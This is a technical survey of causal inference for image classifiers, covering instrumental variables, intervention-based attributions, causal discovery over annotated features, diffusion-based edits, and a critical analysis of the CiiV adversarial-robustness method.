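# Causal graphs and instrumental variables for estimating how input features affect image classifiers

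## Causal graphs, confounders and instruments

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "camel". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers until the network gives the right labels for a large set of pictures that people have already labelled. The network may base its answer on a feature that makes the label true or on one that merely tends to appear alongside it. Since about 2019, several research groups have used instrumental variables to try to separate the two kinds of feature. Economists developed this method from the 1920s on to estimate the effect of one quantity on another where nobody could run a proper experiment, as Imbens (2014) recounts in *Instrumental Variables*. The survey *Towards Trustworthy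 and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023) lists four works that use random or adversarial disturbances of the data as the instrument.

### Cows and grass

The usual illustration is a cow in a field. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a network can do well in training by detecting grass, as *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial recognition service three photographs of cows. For an Alpine pasture it returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one seaside picture its top five labels included no animal at all, and for another it got only as far as "mammal". (The equally well-known story of a network that takes green landscapes for cows and beige ones for camels, in Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues' *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is a thought experiment. Nobody trained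 that network.)

Three photographs prove little, but Beery and her co-authors also measured the problem with wildlife cameras, which stay in one place and so keep nearly the same background. Their network mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from locations it had trained on and 41.04% from other locations in the same region. The overall mix of species was similar, so it probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal cut these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. Background clutter evidently causes some of the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so lighting or the strip of background left inside the crop must matter too.

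Newer models are still vulnerable to correlations between objects and backgrounds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) finds this vulnerability in the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that link pictures with text.

Training error alone can't settle which of two correlated features matters. Suppose that every cow picture shows grass and no other picture does. The rules "cow-shaped animal" and "grass" then make the same predictions on every training picture, so their error rates are identical. A looser correlation helps only somewhat. If 90% of cow pictures show grass and few others do, grass is still good evidence, and training that minimises error will use it wherever the animal is small or blurred. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping pictures from different sources apart, since a link that holds at 80% in one country and 90% in another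 can then be recognised as unstable. The normal practice of shuffling all the pictures together removes this information.

Methods that work even under a perfect correlation rely on outside information. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) use patch-by-patch labels on a few hundred pictures to train a second network that separates foreground from background. They then paste foregrounds onto other backgrounds. This works well, but the labels have to specify which part of the picture should count, because the correlation can't reveal it.

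### Writing the assumptions down

A causal graph represents such knowledge as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable is a function of the variables that point to it and a disturbance of its own. Much of the graph's content is in its missing arrows. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) explain in *External Validity* that leaving Z out of the equation for Y is an empirical claim that changing Z does not change Y as long as everything that does appear in the equation is held constant.

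An intervention, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. It replaces the formula for X in the equations with the constant x and removes every arrow into X from the graph. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) stresses that this differs from observing that X = x, which removes no arrows. For example, grass in a photo is evidence about where the photographer stood, and therefore about cows, unless an editor pasted it in afterwards.

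Different causal graphs can fit the same data exactly. Take two normally distributed variables X and Y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.5. With suitable coefficients, this distribution could arise because X causes Y, because Y causes X, or because a third variable causes both. But do(X = 2) moves the average of Y to 1 if X causes Y, and leaves it at 0 otherwise. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) makes the general point that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal model and can't be determined from the observed distribution alone. Collecting more images of the same kind therefore doesn't help determine the effect.

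The treatment is the variable whose effect we want to estimate, and the outcome is the variable it may affect. A confounder is a common cause of both, often unobserved, that makes them correlate even when neither causes the other. For grass and the label "cow", an obvious candidate is where the photo was taken, since farms have both grass and cows. If the location had been recorded, we could compare photos from similar places. Instruments are used when the confounder was not recorded.

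### What an instrument has to do

An instrument is a variable that moves the treatment, is independent of the confounder and affects the outcome only through the treatment. With R for the instrument, X for the treatment, Y for the outcome and C for the confounder, the graph has the chain R → X → Y and the two arrows C → X and C → Y, and nothing else. The tutorial *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (II)* (2025) uses the common names for the conditions:

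- Relevance: R and X are associated.
- Independence: R has nothing to do with C.
- Exclusion: R has no path to Y except through X.

Imbens uses sales of whiting at New York's Fulton fish market on 111 days in 1991 and 1992 to estimate how much less fish people buy when the price rises. A plain regression of log quantity on log price gives a slope of −0.54, or roughly 5.4% less fish for a price 10% higher. But other factors affect both price and quantity. When more buyers turn up, for example, both may rise. The economist Kathryn Graddy, who collected the data, used storms at sea as the instrument. Storms make fish scarce, and there is little reason to think that waves on the previous days change how much people want to buy at a given price. On stormy days the log price was 0.34 higher and the log quantity 0.36 lower. Dividing the change in log quantity by the change in log price gives a slope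 of −1.08 (using unrounded figures), twice the plain estimate. However, the standard error is 0.46, so the data do not firmly rule out a slope of −0.54.

Imbens considers exclusion the most critical of the conditions and usually the most controversial. Randomising the instrument ensures independence but not exclusion. In a flu study he discusses, researchers sent letters to randomly chosen physicians encouraging them to vaccinate their patients. The letters raised vaccination by 11.9 percentage points and lowered flu-related hospital visits by 1.5 points, which implies a reduction of about 0.125 visits per extra vaccination (with a standard error of 0.090, so the effect may well be zero). But a physician who has read the letter may also tell patients to stay away from sick people, in which case the vaccine would not account for the whole 1.5-point drop.

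Instruments that affect many variables at once raise a related problem. An online notebook entry, also titled *Instrumental Variables* (2021), credits Jonathan Mellon with observing that each new treatment researchers study with the same instrument is another path through which that instrument might affect the outcome. Mellon counted 176 potential violations of the exclusion restriction for weather alone. The problem also applies to image classifiers, because perturbing an image to change one feature will probably change others.

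### The ratio, derived

Suppose that all the relations are linear:

X = aR + bC + U

Y = βX + gC + V

Here U and V stand for whatever else affects X and Y, all variables have mean 0, and R, C, U and V are independent of each other. The wanted effect is β. Regressing Y on X gives the slope

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = β + bg · Var(C) / Var(X).

Khamseh's lecture slides, *Methods for Causal Inference*, label the two parts of this sum the "causal term" and the "bias term". The bias can be positive or negative and of any size, and a bigger sample does not shrink it.

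Now take the covariance of R with both sides of the equation for Y:

Cov(R, Y) = β · Cov(R, X) + g · Cov(R, C) + Cov(R, V).

The last two terms are zero because R is independent of C and V. Exclusion has already done its work, since otherwise the equation for Y would contain a term in R. And relevance means that a is not zero, so Cov(R, X) = a · Var(R) is not zero either and one may divide by it:

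β = Cov(R, Y) / Cov(R, X).

This is the instrumental-variable ratio. Computing it doesn't require measuring C or knowing what C is. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) adds a fourth condition, that the instrument carry information about the outcome. In the linear model, this condition fails only when β = 0, and the ratio is then correctly 0.

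Two-stage least squares arrives at the same number by another road. The first stage regresses X on R and keeps the prediction X̂ = âR, where â = Cov(R, X) / Var(R). This is the part of the treatment that the instrument accounts for, free of the confounder. The second stage regresses Y on X̂, with slope

Cov(X̂, Y) / Var(X̂) = â · Cov(R, Y) / (â² · Var(R)) = Cov(R, Y) / Cov(R, X).

With a single instrument, the two forms are equivalent, but the two-stage form also extends to several instruments and additional observed variables. Hartford, Lewis and colleagues (2016), in *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks*, identify its two strong assumptions: the relations are linear, and the treatment affects every unit in the same way. Neural networks are far from linear, so interpreting the estimate for them requires separate discussion.

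A small example shows the arithmetic. Let C, R and U be independent with variance 1, and let

X = C + R + U and Y = 2X + 3C.

Raising X by one from outside raises Y by 2, so the true effect is 2. Ordinary regression gives a slope of 9/3 = 3, because Cov(X, Y) = 2 · 3 + 3 · 1 = 9 and Var(X) = 3. The extra 1 comes from the confounder C. When X happens to equal 1, the expected value of C is 1/3, and C adds three times that to Y. Substituting X into the second equation gives Y = 2R + 5C + 2U, so Cov(R, Y) = 2. Since Cov(R, X) = 1, the ratio is 2. In the two-stage version, the first stage gives â = 1, so the second stage regresses Y on R itself and also gives a slope of 2. The blog post *Instrumental variables analysis for non-economists* gives a few lines of code for a similar simulation with 10,000 random draws and a true effect of 1.3. By the bias formula above, ordinary regression in that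 simulation would give about 1.77.

A weak instrument magnifies the bias from even a slight violation of exclusion. In the same example, if R also affects Y directly, with coefficient h, exclusion fails and the ratio becomes β + h/a. With h = 0.1 and a = 1, the ratio is 2.1, close enough to the true 2 for most purposes. If a is only 0.05, the ratio is 4, while ordinary regression gives about 3.5, which is closer to 2.

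Weak instruments can also give misleading results in finite samples, even when they are otherwise valid. Angrist and Krueger estimated the effect of schooling on earnings using people's quarter of birth, which shifts years of schooling only slightly. They combined it with year and state of birth to make many instruments. Bound, Jaeger and Baker repeated the analysis with randomly generated quarters of birth. These carry no information about the effect of schooling, so the confidence intervals should have been very wide, but Imbens reports that the standard method still produced narrow ones.

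### Effect on the output, effect on the label

So far Y has been "the outcome", but for a classifier this can mean either the network's output or the true label. The effect on the output is how the trained network's prediction changes when someone changes an input feature. The effect on the label is how the true label would change if someone changed a feature of the pictured scene. For example, erasing the grass from a photograph of a cow may sharply lower the network's score for "cow", which is a large effect on the output. Removing the grass from the actual field has zero effect on the label, because the animal is still a cow.

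An example from Arjovsky and colleagues, with the letters changed, makes the difference numerical. A is a cause of Y, and B is a by-product of Y:

Y = A + noise, B = Y + noise.

If A and the noise in Y both have variance 10 and the noise in B has variance 1, the least-squares predictor of Y from A and B is roughly 0.09A + 0.91B. It gives more weight to the by-product, B, because B tracks Y more closely than A does, and it is the best linear predictor as long as conditions don't change. Raising B by one raises the predictor's output by 0.91 but leaves Y unchanged. Raising A by one raises Y by 1, but changing A alone in the predictor's input raises the output by only 0.09.

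Which effects an instrument can estimate depends first on whether Y is the network's output or the true label. Only the picture and the network cause the output, and the researcher has both, so they can change the picture and run the network again. The rest of the picture can still confound the effect of the feature of interest, but the researcher can observe it. If Y is the true label, its causes are in the scene that was photographed, and rerunning the network gives no information about them. An instrument might be useful in that case, but it would have to change something in the scene, which editing a finished photograph does not do.

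Accuracy on images with unusual backgrounds is a poor measure of either effect. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025), which tests 18 CLIP variants, points out that accuracy may drop because a model confuses similar classes, and that high accuracy does not prove that a model attends to the object.

### Adversarial examples

Several of the instrument studies judge their methods by resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, usually imperceptibly, to make a classifier mislabel them. Three standard tests recur in these studies, described here from weakest to strongest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the direction of change for each pixel that raises the classifier's error and takes one step that way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever the total change exceeds the allowed size, brings the image back within the limit. AutoAttack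 runs several kinds of attack, including one that needs no gradients, and counts the classifier as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Each test also specifies the allowed size of the change and how to measure it. For example, *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) runs PGD both with a limit on the largest change to any single pixel value and with a limit on the overall length of the change. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack of a stated size. High robust accuracy under FGSM alone is weak evidence of resistance, because PGD or AutoAttack may find errors that a single step missed. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

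## Changing inputs directly in a trained network

Anyone with a trained network can change its inputs and run it again, so measuring a treatment's effect on the output does not require an instrumental variable, at least when the treatment is a number the network takes as input.

### The average causal effect of an input

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, turned this idea into a measure. They treat the network as a causal graph in which each neuron is a variable and arrows run from every layer to the next. Since each neuron is a fixed function of the neurons in the previous layer, one can substitute the formulas into each other until only the inputs and the output remain: y = f(x₁, …, xₖ). No arrows connect the inputs to each other, because changing one pixel does not change the next. The inputs may still share hidden causes, which is why neighbouring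 pixels tend to look alike.

Write E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] for the average output when input i is fixed at α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The average causal effect of the value α is then

ACE(α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over all values α in the input's range, each counted as equally likely. If the average output is the same whatever the value of xᵢ, the effect is zero everywhere. That can happen even when the input matters. With y = x₁ · x₂ and an x₂ that averages zero, x₁ has an average effect of zero, although it changes the output for every single input in which x₂ is not zero.

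The obvious way to compute the average is to overwrite xᵢ with α in every training example, run the network on all of them and take the mean. Chattopadhyay and colleagues considered this too slow and too noisy for large inputs, so they approximate f by its second-order Taylor expansion around μ, the vector of the inputs' means with α in position i:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ · Σⱼ Σₗ (∂²f / ∂xⱼ∂xₗ)(μ) · Cov(xⱼ, xₗ).

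The first-order terms drop out because deviations from the mean average to zero. The covariances come from the training data, except those involving xᵢ, which are zero because xᵢ is now constant. For example, let f = x₁ · x₂², where x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1. With x₁ set to α, putting the mean of x₂ into f gives 0, but the correction term adds ½ · 2α · 1 = α, which is the correct expected value. A shortcut that avoids computing all the second derivatives cut the time per computation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds on a network with four hidden layers for handwritten digits. Fitting a polynomial in α to the computed values then gives further values with almost no computation.

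The expansion assumes a smooth network. Many networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Such a network is locally linear almost everywhere, so its second derivatives are zero there, apart from any curvature in the last step that turns scores into probabilities. The formula then amounts to little more than running the network on the average picture, usually a grey blur, with one pixel changed.

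Their most informative experiment used simulated sequences in which only the first three entries determine the class. A small recurrent network, which reads the entries one after another, learned the task with 98.94% accuracy. The method estimated positive effects for the first two entries and zero for the third. When the researchers replaced each of these entries with noise in a million test sequences, the prediction changed 1,956 times for the first, 9 times for the second and never for the third. The network had not learned to use the third entry, so the method correctly reported that it had no effect on the output, even though it affected the label. Integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up the slope of the output along a line from a reference input to the actual one, missed this.

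The other main experiments cover iris flowers, flight recordings and generated digits. For the irises, the method showed that small petals favour one species and large petals another, and so did a decision tree trained on the same data. None of these experiments explains an image classifier. The digit experiment goes in the opposite direction, from a code for each digit to the pixels of a generated image.

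Leaving out arrows between inputs is reasonable for pixels but not for a table of facts about people. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from the same group, uses the example of a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education in the real world, but overwriting the status input doesn't change the education input, so the 2019 method captures only direct effects. The later paper adds trainable connections between the inputs, which requires at least partial knowledge of the real causal graph and the assumption that it has no hidden confounders.

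### Why a hidden cause of the pixels does no harm

Suppose that sunlight, C, brightens two pixels, X₁ and X₂, and that the network computes Y = f(X₁, X₂). The two pixels then tend to be bright together, so comparing pictures with bright and dark X₁ mixes the effects of both. The causal graph has no arrow from C to Y, because sunlight affects the network's output only through the pixels. Overwriting X₁ removes the arrow from C to X₁ and leaves the distribution of X₂ unchanged. Therefore E[Y | do(X₁ = x)] is the average of f(x, X₂) over the usual distribution of X₂, and estimating it doesn't require measuring C.

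*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) makes the argument precise by giving each feature two variables, one for the true feature of the object and one for the number that goes into the program. The two are normally equal, but an intervention on the input changes the number without changing the true feature. The only causal knowledge this requires is that the inputs cause the output, so it doesn't matter how the true features affect each other.

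In their example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, and both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability and always agree. The function ignores x₂, yet its average output is 1 among cases with x₂ = 1 and 0 among cases with x₂ = 0, so comparing observed cases suggests that x₂ has an effect of 1. Overwriting x₂ with either value gives an average output of ½, so the estimated effect is 0, which is correct. Janzing and colleagues were arguing against the theory behind the widely used explanation program SHAP, because that theory called for averages over observed cases. The program mostly approximated these averages by overwriting inputs, which they consider the right method anyway.

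If we write a random number into a pixel, the instrument is identical to the treatment, R = X. The instrumental-variable ratio Cov(R, Y) / Cov(R, X) then becomes Cov(X, Y) / Var(X), the ordinary regression slope. Its bias term is zero because X no longer depends on C. The same reasoning applies to the activations of an inner layer, which anyone with full access to the network can also overwrite.

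Changing inputs directly can produce unrealistic pictures. If we fix one pixel at white and average over all pictures, the average includes night scenes with a single white dot, and how the network treats those may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs. The bigger limitation is that few people want to know the effect of a single pixel.

### Properties that nobody can set as one number

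A more natural question is whether a bird classifier relies on the shape of the bill. That shape is spread over many pixels, in a different place in each photograph, so no single input represents it. The researcher has only an annotator's label, such as "curved". Comparing the predictions for curved and straight bills reintroduces confounding, because birds with curved bills also differ in colour, size and habitat.

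Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, show that explanations based on correlations can mislead. They trained a network to tell horizontal from vertical bars, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical ones green. Redrawing each bar in the other colour did not change the predictions, so the effect of colour on the output was zero. A correlation-based explanation method nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0.

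If redrawing is impossible, one can try to adjust for the confounder. Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Using Causal Inference to Globally Understand Black Box Predictors Beyond Saliency Maps*, treat the true label as the confounder and test whether the feature and prediction are still related among examples with the same label. They tried this on a program that returned the correct answer without using the input. Its output was strongly associated with one of the input's features, but the test correctly found no significant use of that feature. However, the test requires the feature to vary within each label, so it can't be used if, for example, all circles are red and all squares are green. It also assumes that only the label links the feature to the rest of the picture, which is implausible for photographs.

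In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) define what it means for a property of a picture to be a cause. They point out that pixels make up bill shape, as atoms make up a table, rather than cause it. Their definition covers any person, animal or machine that reacts to pictures. Let T be the reaction, either 0 or 1. A manipulation, man(I = i), replaces the picture with picture i and changes nothing else in the world. Two pictures belong to the same observational class if T is equally probable when they occur naturally, and to the same causal class if T is equally probable when someone introduces them by manipulation. The visual cause of T is the variable that says which causal class a picture belongs to. The spurious correlate is whatever else in the picture helps to predict T.

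In their example, a hidden coin toss puts a vertical bar into the picture and also makes T more likely by another route. A second toss adds a horizontal bar, which affects T through the picture alone. Their model gives these probabilities that T = 1:

| Picture contains | When it occurs naturally | When someone puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| no bars | 0 | 1/6 |
| vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
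| both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

In natural pictures, T is twice as common with a vertical bar as without one (2/3 against 1/3), yet drawing one in has no effect on T. The four observational classes merge into two causal ones, and the visual cause is the horizontal bar. Chalupka and colleagues prove that, barring numerical coincidences, causal classes are observational classes or unions of them. One experiment per observational class is therefore enough to find the visual cause. They also trained a network to switch the visual cause on or off by editing the picture. Its edits failed almost 40% of the time at first and about 6% after twenty rounds of testing its edits and adding the results to the training data.

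Intervening on the visual cause means replacing the picture with one in which the cause has the new value and the spurious correlate keeps its old one. Chalupka and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes no such picture exists, because the cause and the correlate may depend on the same pixels. This can happen if, for instance, the cause is average brightness and the correlate is the presence of a certain shape.

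The definition of a visual cause becomes almost trivial when the reaction is a classifier's output. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) observes that the observational and causal classes are then identical, because hidden variables can affect the prediction only through the pixels. The visual cause therefore groups pictures by their output. One can still search for the smallest edit that moves a picture into another group, but the result is a set of changed pixels that isn't labelled as a feature such as bill shape.

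### Learning a graph over named features

Sani and colleagues therefore start from named features that people have annotated, and try to learn the causal graph connecting these features with the prediction. They use FCI, an existing algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. FCI starts with a line between every two variables and deletes the line if the two are independent given some set of the others. It then works out arrowheads from the pattern of independences. Sani and colleagues specify in advance only that the prediction causes none of the features. An arrow from a feature to the prediction means that the feature is a cause of the prediction, a two-headed arrow means that they share a hidden common cause, and an arrow with a circle at its tail means that either is possible given the data.

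A simulation shows how the FCI algorithm can detect a confounder that is missing from its data. The pictures contain horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles make a certain behaviour more likely, while horizontal bars and circles make a rectangle more likely. A standard network trained on 5,000 such pictures predicted the behaviour with 81% accuracy. The researchers then withheld the data on circles from FCI. Rectangles were still correlated with the predicted behaviour, but FCI correctly put a two-headed arrow between them, which indicates a hidden common cause.

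Among pictures that match on vertical bars, the presence of a horizontal bar is unrelated to the prediction. Among those that also contain a rectangle, the two are related, because a rectangle without a horizontal bar to explain it makes a circle more likely. This pattern arises only if arrows point into "rectangle" from both the horizontal bar's side and the prediction's side. The prediction cannot cause the rectangle, so the arrow on its side must come from a hidden variable.

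The researchers trained a network to sort bird photographs into nine groups, and it reached 86.57% accuracy. They then ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, with 26 annotated attributes per bird. FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes of the prediction. A second experiment used 239 chest X-rays, about half of them showing pneumonia, and the network classified about 75% correctly. FCI consistently identified atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion as possible causes of the prediction, and doctors associate all three with pneumonia.

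These results are plausible, but there is no other way to check them because nobody knows which features the two networks used. The count of "possible causes" also includes arrows with a circle at the tail, where confounding is still possible. A missing arrow may only mean that there were too few data to detect a dependence, especially with 239 X-rays. The method's practical advantage is that it needs only the network's predictions and the annotations, not access to the network itself.

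Sani and colleagues also cite a much cruder test. Google's image-labelling service had given the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer. When someone recoloured the hand light beige, the label changed to "monocular". This test is more convincing in one respect, because it actually intervened on a named property, but a single picture shows little about the service in general.

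### Gradual edits

Image-editing models make this kind of test possible for many properties. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise step by step and accepts instructions such as "change the fur color to black". At each step the model makes two estimates of the noise, e(c) with the instruction c and e(∅) without it, and combines them as

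e(∅) + s · (e(c) − e(∅)).

A larger guidance scale s makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. Raising s in small steps gives a series of pictures in which, for example, a dog's fur gradually darkens. Penzel and Denzler run the classifier on each picture and average the absolute slope of its output along the series. A score of 0.01 means that the output shifts by about one percentage point per step. If the property has only two states, the score is the absolute difference between the two outputs. The intermediate steps matter when an effect reverses. For example, grey hair may raise the predicted age, while fully white hair may lower it again because some young people bleach theirs. To rule out random fluctuation, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check how often the shuffled series scores as high as the real one.

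They tested the method on two deliberately biased networks and an unbiased one. They trained the first only on dark cats and light dogs, the second only on light cats and dark dogs, and the third on the full data. When they darkened a light dog's fur, the predictions of both biased networks changed and the unbiased network's did not. But the scores for this picture were close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. The gap was clearer over all test pictures of dark cats, where the biased networks scored 0.0047 and 0.0031 and the unbiased one scored 0.0015.

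They also used the score to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the biased networks, it was right 84% and 82% of the time, compared with 68% and 67% for the best of six common explanation methods. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods, because the score is calculated from the outputs whose change it predicts.

Two further experiments did not use the editing model. In skin-cancer data, coloured patches appear next to harmless moles, so a network may learn that a patch means "harmless". Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into pictures of melanomas. A network trained on data with this bias scored 0.00531, against 0.00061 for one trained without patches, and on average the biased network switched its answer to "harmless". In the other experiment, they changed the scene itself by turning each toy animal on a turntable and photographing it from different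 angles. CLIP matched the pictures to the correct name best when the animal stood sideways.

Image-editing models can change more than the instruction asks for. The appendix to the 2025 preprint of *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* shows two failures when the instruction was to change the background and keep the fur colour. In one, the background hardly changed but the animal did. In the other, the background changed as intended, but a different subject appeared in front of it. Penzel and Denzler then used a simple filter to darken or brighten the edges of the pictures, but this also affected parts of some animals. At the strongest settings, the unbiased network classified some dogs as cats.

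Better training data of the same kind would not fully solve this problem. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that pictures and their labels almost never determine what a picture would have looked like if one property had been different, even when the causal graph of the properties is known. For example, if most older people in a collection of portraits are men, a model trained on it may turn a woman into a man when asked to make her older. It may also turn her hair grey. Because age causes grey hair, that change is correct if the question is what she would look like at seventy, but it is an error if the question is how the classifier responds to the other signs of age. Which changes count as accidental therefore depends on the causal graph and on the effect one wants to measure.

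An accidental change to another property biases the estimate just as an exclusion violation biases the instrumental-variable ratio. If each step of the edit changes the intended property by a and the other property by b, and the output responds to the other property with slope γ, the estimate is off by γ · b/a. In the failed edit where the background hardly changed, a was close to zero, so nearly all of the measured response would have come from changes to the animal.

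Penzel and Denzler recommend inspecting the edited pictures, and they did so themselves for some of their tests. People can see when a dog has turned into something else, but not faint changes in texture, which can strongly affect a classifier, as adversarial examples show. In the test with the light dog, such changes were probably unimportant. When the same editing model darkened the background of that picture, the three networks' outputs shifted by at most 0.0006 per step, compared with about 0.01 for changes to the fur.

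## Retina-like masks as the instrument

Instruments can also be used to train a classifier, not just to explain a finished one. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) proposes a training method called CiiV, short for "causal intervention by instrumental variable". The network receives several copies of each picture, each with a different random mask that blacks out some of the pixels. This mask is the instrument. An extra term in the training objective penalises certain differences between the network's responses to the copies. The method aims to make the network resist adversarial examples without training on any.

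### The graph and the claim about attacks

In their causal graph, R is the mask, X the picture, C a confounding pattern and Y the prediction. The arrows are R → X → Y, C → X and C → Y, as in the standard graph for an instrument. One of their examples of C is the number of vertical edges in a picture of a handwritten digit. Pictures of a "1" contain many vertical edges, so a network may learn to count them instead of recognising the digit. An attacker can then make the network predict "1" by adding a few vertical edges, which is much easier than redrawing the digit.

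Tang and colleagues extend this explanation to adversarial examples in general. Let ŷ be the wrong answer that the attacker wants and δ the change to the picture x. They argue that an imperceptible δ can't alter the causal effect of the picture, so a successful attack must increase the difference

P(Y = ŷ | X = x + δ) − P(Y = ŷ | do(X = x + δ)),

which is the part of the prediction that is due to confounding.

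If Y is the network's output, however, this difference is always zero, since the output depends only on the pixels. The arrow C → Y is then also wrong, because the edges are part of the picture. *CausAdv* (2024), which proposes a way to detect adversarial examples, likewise describes both C and R in CiiV as embedded in the input image. The formula makes more sense if the second term refers to the true label, which an imperceptible change doesn't affect, but then it only restates the definition of an adversarial example.

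Tang and colleagues also make the empirical claim that the patterns attackers exploit are correlated with labels in the training data and are not just arbitrary quirks of the network. They cite earlier studies in support and illustrate the claim with a toy dataset they built.

### Shapes and coloured blocks

The dataset has 12,000 pictures, each showing a triangle, a square or a circle together with small coloured blocks. The shape is the label. Each block in a triangle picture has an 80% chance of being blue, a 10% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red. The common colour is green in square pictures and red in circle pictures.

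Tang and colleagues trained one network normally and another with CiiV, and attacked both with PGD. The attack on the normally trained network mostly changed colours and hardly altered the shapes. It changed the blue blocks in triangle pictures and the red blocks in circle pictures to green, and painted entire square pictures red. When PGD attacked the CiiV network, it altered the shapes and left the overall colours mostly unchanged.

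So the ordinary network did rely on colour, even though a rule based on shape would have been right every time. But the evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often each kind of change occurred. The attack could also change each pixel value by half its full range, sixteen times the limit in the main experiments, and the results are plainly visible. Since the researchers planted the correlation, the experiment doesn't show whether imperceptible attacks on real photographs exploit correlations of this kind.

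### From added noise to masks

In a linear model, two values of the instrument, such as stormy and calm days at the fish market, are enough to estimate the effect, which is the difference between the two outputs divided by the difference between the two inputs. For pictures, the simplest such instrument would be random noise added to the pixels, which other researchers have used. Tang and colleagues decided against it because noise is as hard to interpret as the adversarial change itself, so it doesn't guide the network toward particular features. They also expected training on the difference between two outputs to converge badly, since it pushes the outputs in opposite directions.

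Tang and colleagues base their alternative on the human eye. *Foveation*, a review by Pramod and Deza (2026), describes how light receptors are densely packed in the fovea, a small region near the centre of the retina, and become much sparser towards the edge. Each eye movement therefore gives a different sample of the scene. Tang and colleagues conjecture that these samples work like an instrument, and that this is why people ignore patterns that fool networks.

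Pramod and Deza also discuss the idea that the retina's uneven sampling protects people from adversarial images, but they treat it as an open hypothesis. One experiment they review found that training on imitations of peripheral vision made networks more robust to geometric distortions than to noise-like ones. That is not very encouraging for CiiV, because adversarial changes usually look like noise.

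A CiiV mask has one of nine centres, at 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6 of the picture's width and height. It keeps a pixel at distance z from the centre if

g(z) + ε > 0.9,

where ε is a random number between 0 and 1. The function g equals 1 at the centre and falls with distance:

g(z) = ((m − z + 10) / (m + 10))^0.3,

where m is the largest distance in the picture. The probability of keeping a pixel is therefore g(z) + 0.1, or 1 if that sum is larger.

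These masks remove far fewer pixels than the comparison with the retina suggests. In a 32-by-32-pixel image, a mask centred in the middle keeps everything within about 10 pixels of the centre and roughly 80% of the pixels in the corners. On average, it keeps about 95% of all pixels, as does a mask centred near a corner.

Before applying the mask, CiiV also adds a random offset between -0.9 and 0.9 to the picture's brightness, which is on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets negative values to zero. It then averages three such versions. Tang and colleagues present this as an imitation of how the eye reacts to different light levels. The causal graph doesn't include the offsets, but they affect the results considerably.

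### The loss

Let αᵣ be the coverage of mask r, which is the share of pixels it keeps. The main assumption is that the network's response to the masked picture is

Fᵣ = αᵣ · T + K,

where T is the causal effect of the whole picture and K is a confounding term that is the same for every mask. For two masks i and j, the CiiV loss is

L = |αⱼ · Fᵢ − αᵢ · Fⱼ|.

Substituting the assumed responses gives

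L = |αⱼαᵢT + αⱼK − αᵢαⱼT − αᵢK| = |αⱼ − αᵢ| · |K|.

The causal term cancels, so reducing L requires reducing K. Training minimises the usual classification error plus a weighted sum of L over pairs of masks. In practice, F is the vector of activations in a feature layer just before the final classification step.

For example, suppose the masks keep 60% and 40% of the pixels, T = 10 and K = 2. The responses are then 8 and 6, so L = |0.4 · 8 − 0.6 · 6| = 0.4. This equals the difference in coverage times K, or 0.2 · 2.

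If both masks have the same coverage, L is zero however large K is, and the loss does nothing to suppress confounding. CiiV's masks come close to this case, which makes coverage a very weak instrument. By the formula above, their coverages typically differ by about one percentage point or less, so a K of 2 would add at most about 0.02 to the loss. Estimating T directly would run into the same problem, because the denominator of (Fᵢ − Fⱼ) / (αᵢ − αⱼ) would be close to zero.

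When αᵢ and αⱼ are both near 0.95, the loss is approximately 0.95 · |Fᵢ − Fⱼ|, which penalises the network whenever its activations differ between two copies of the same picture. This penalty may well be useful, but it does not separate causal features from confounding ones.

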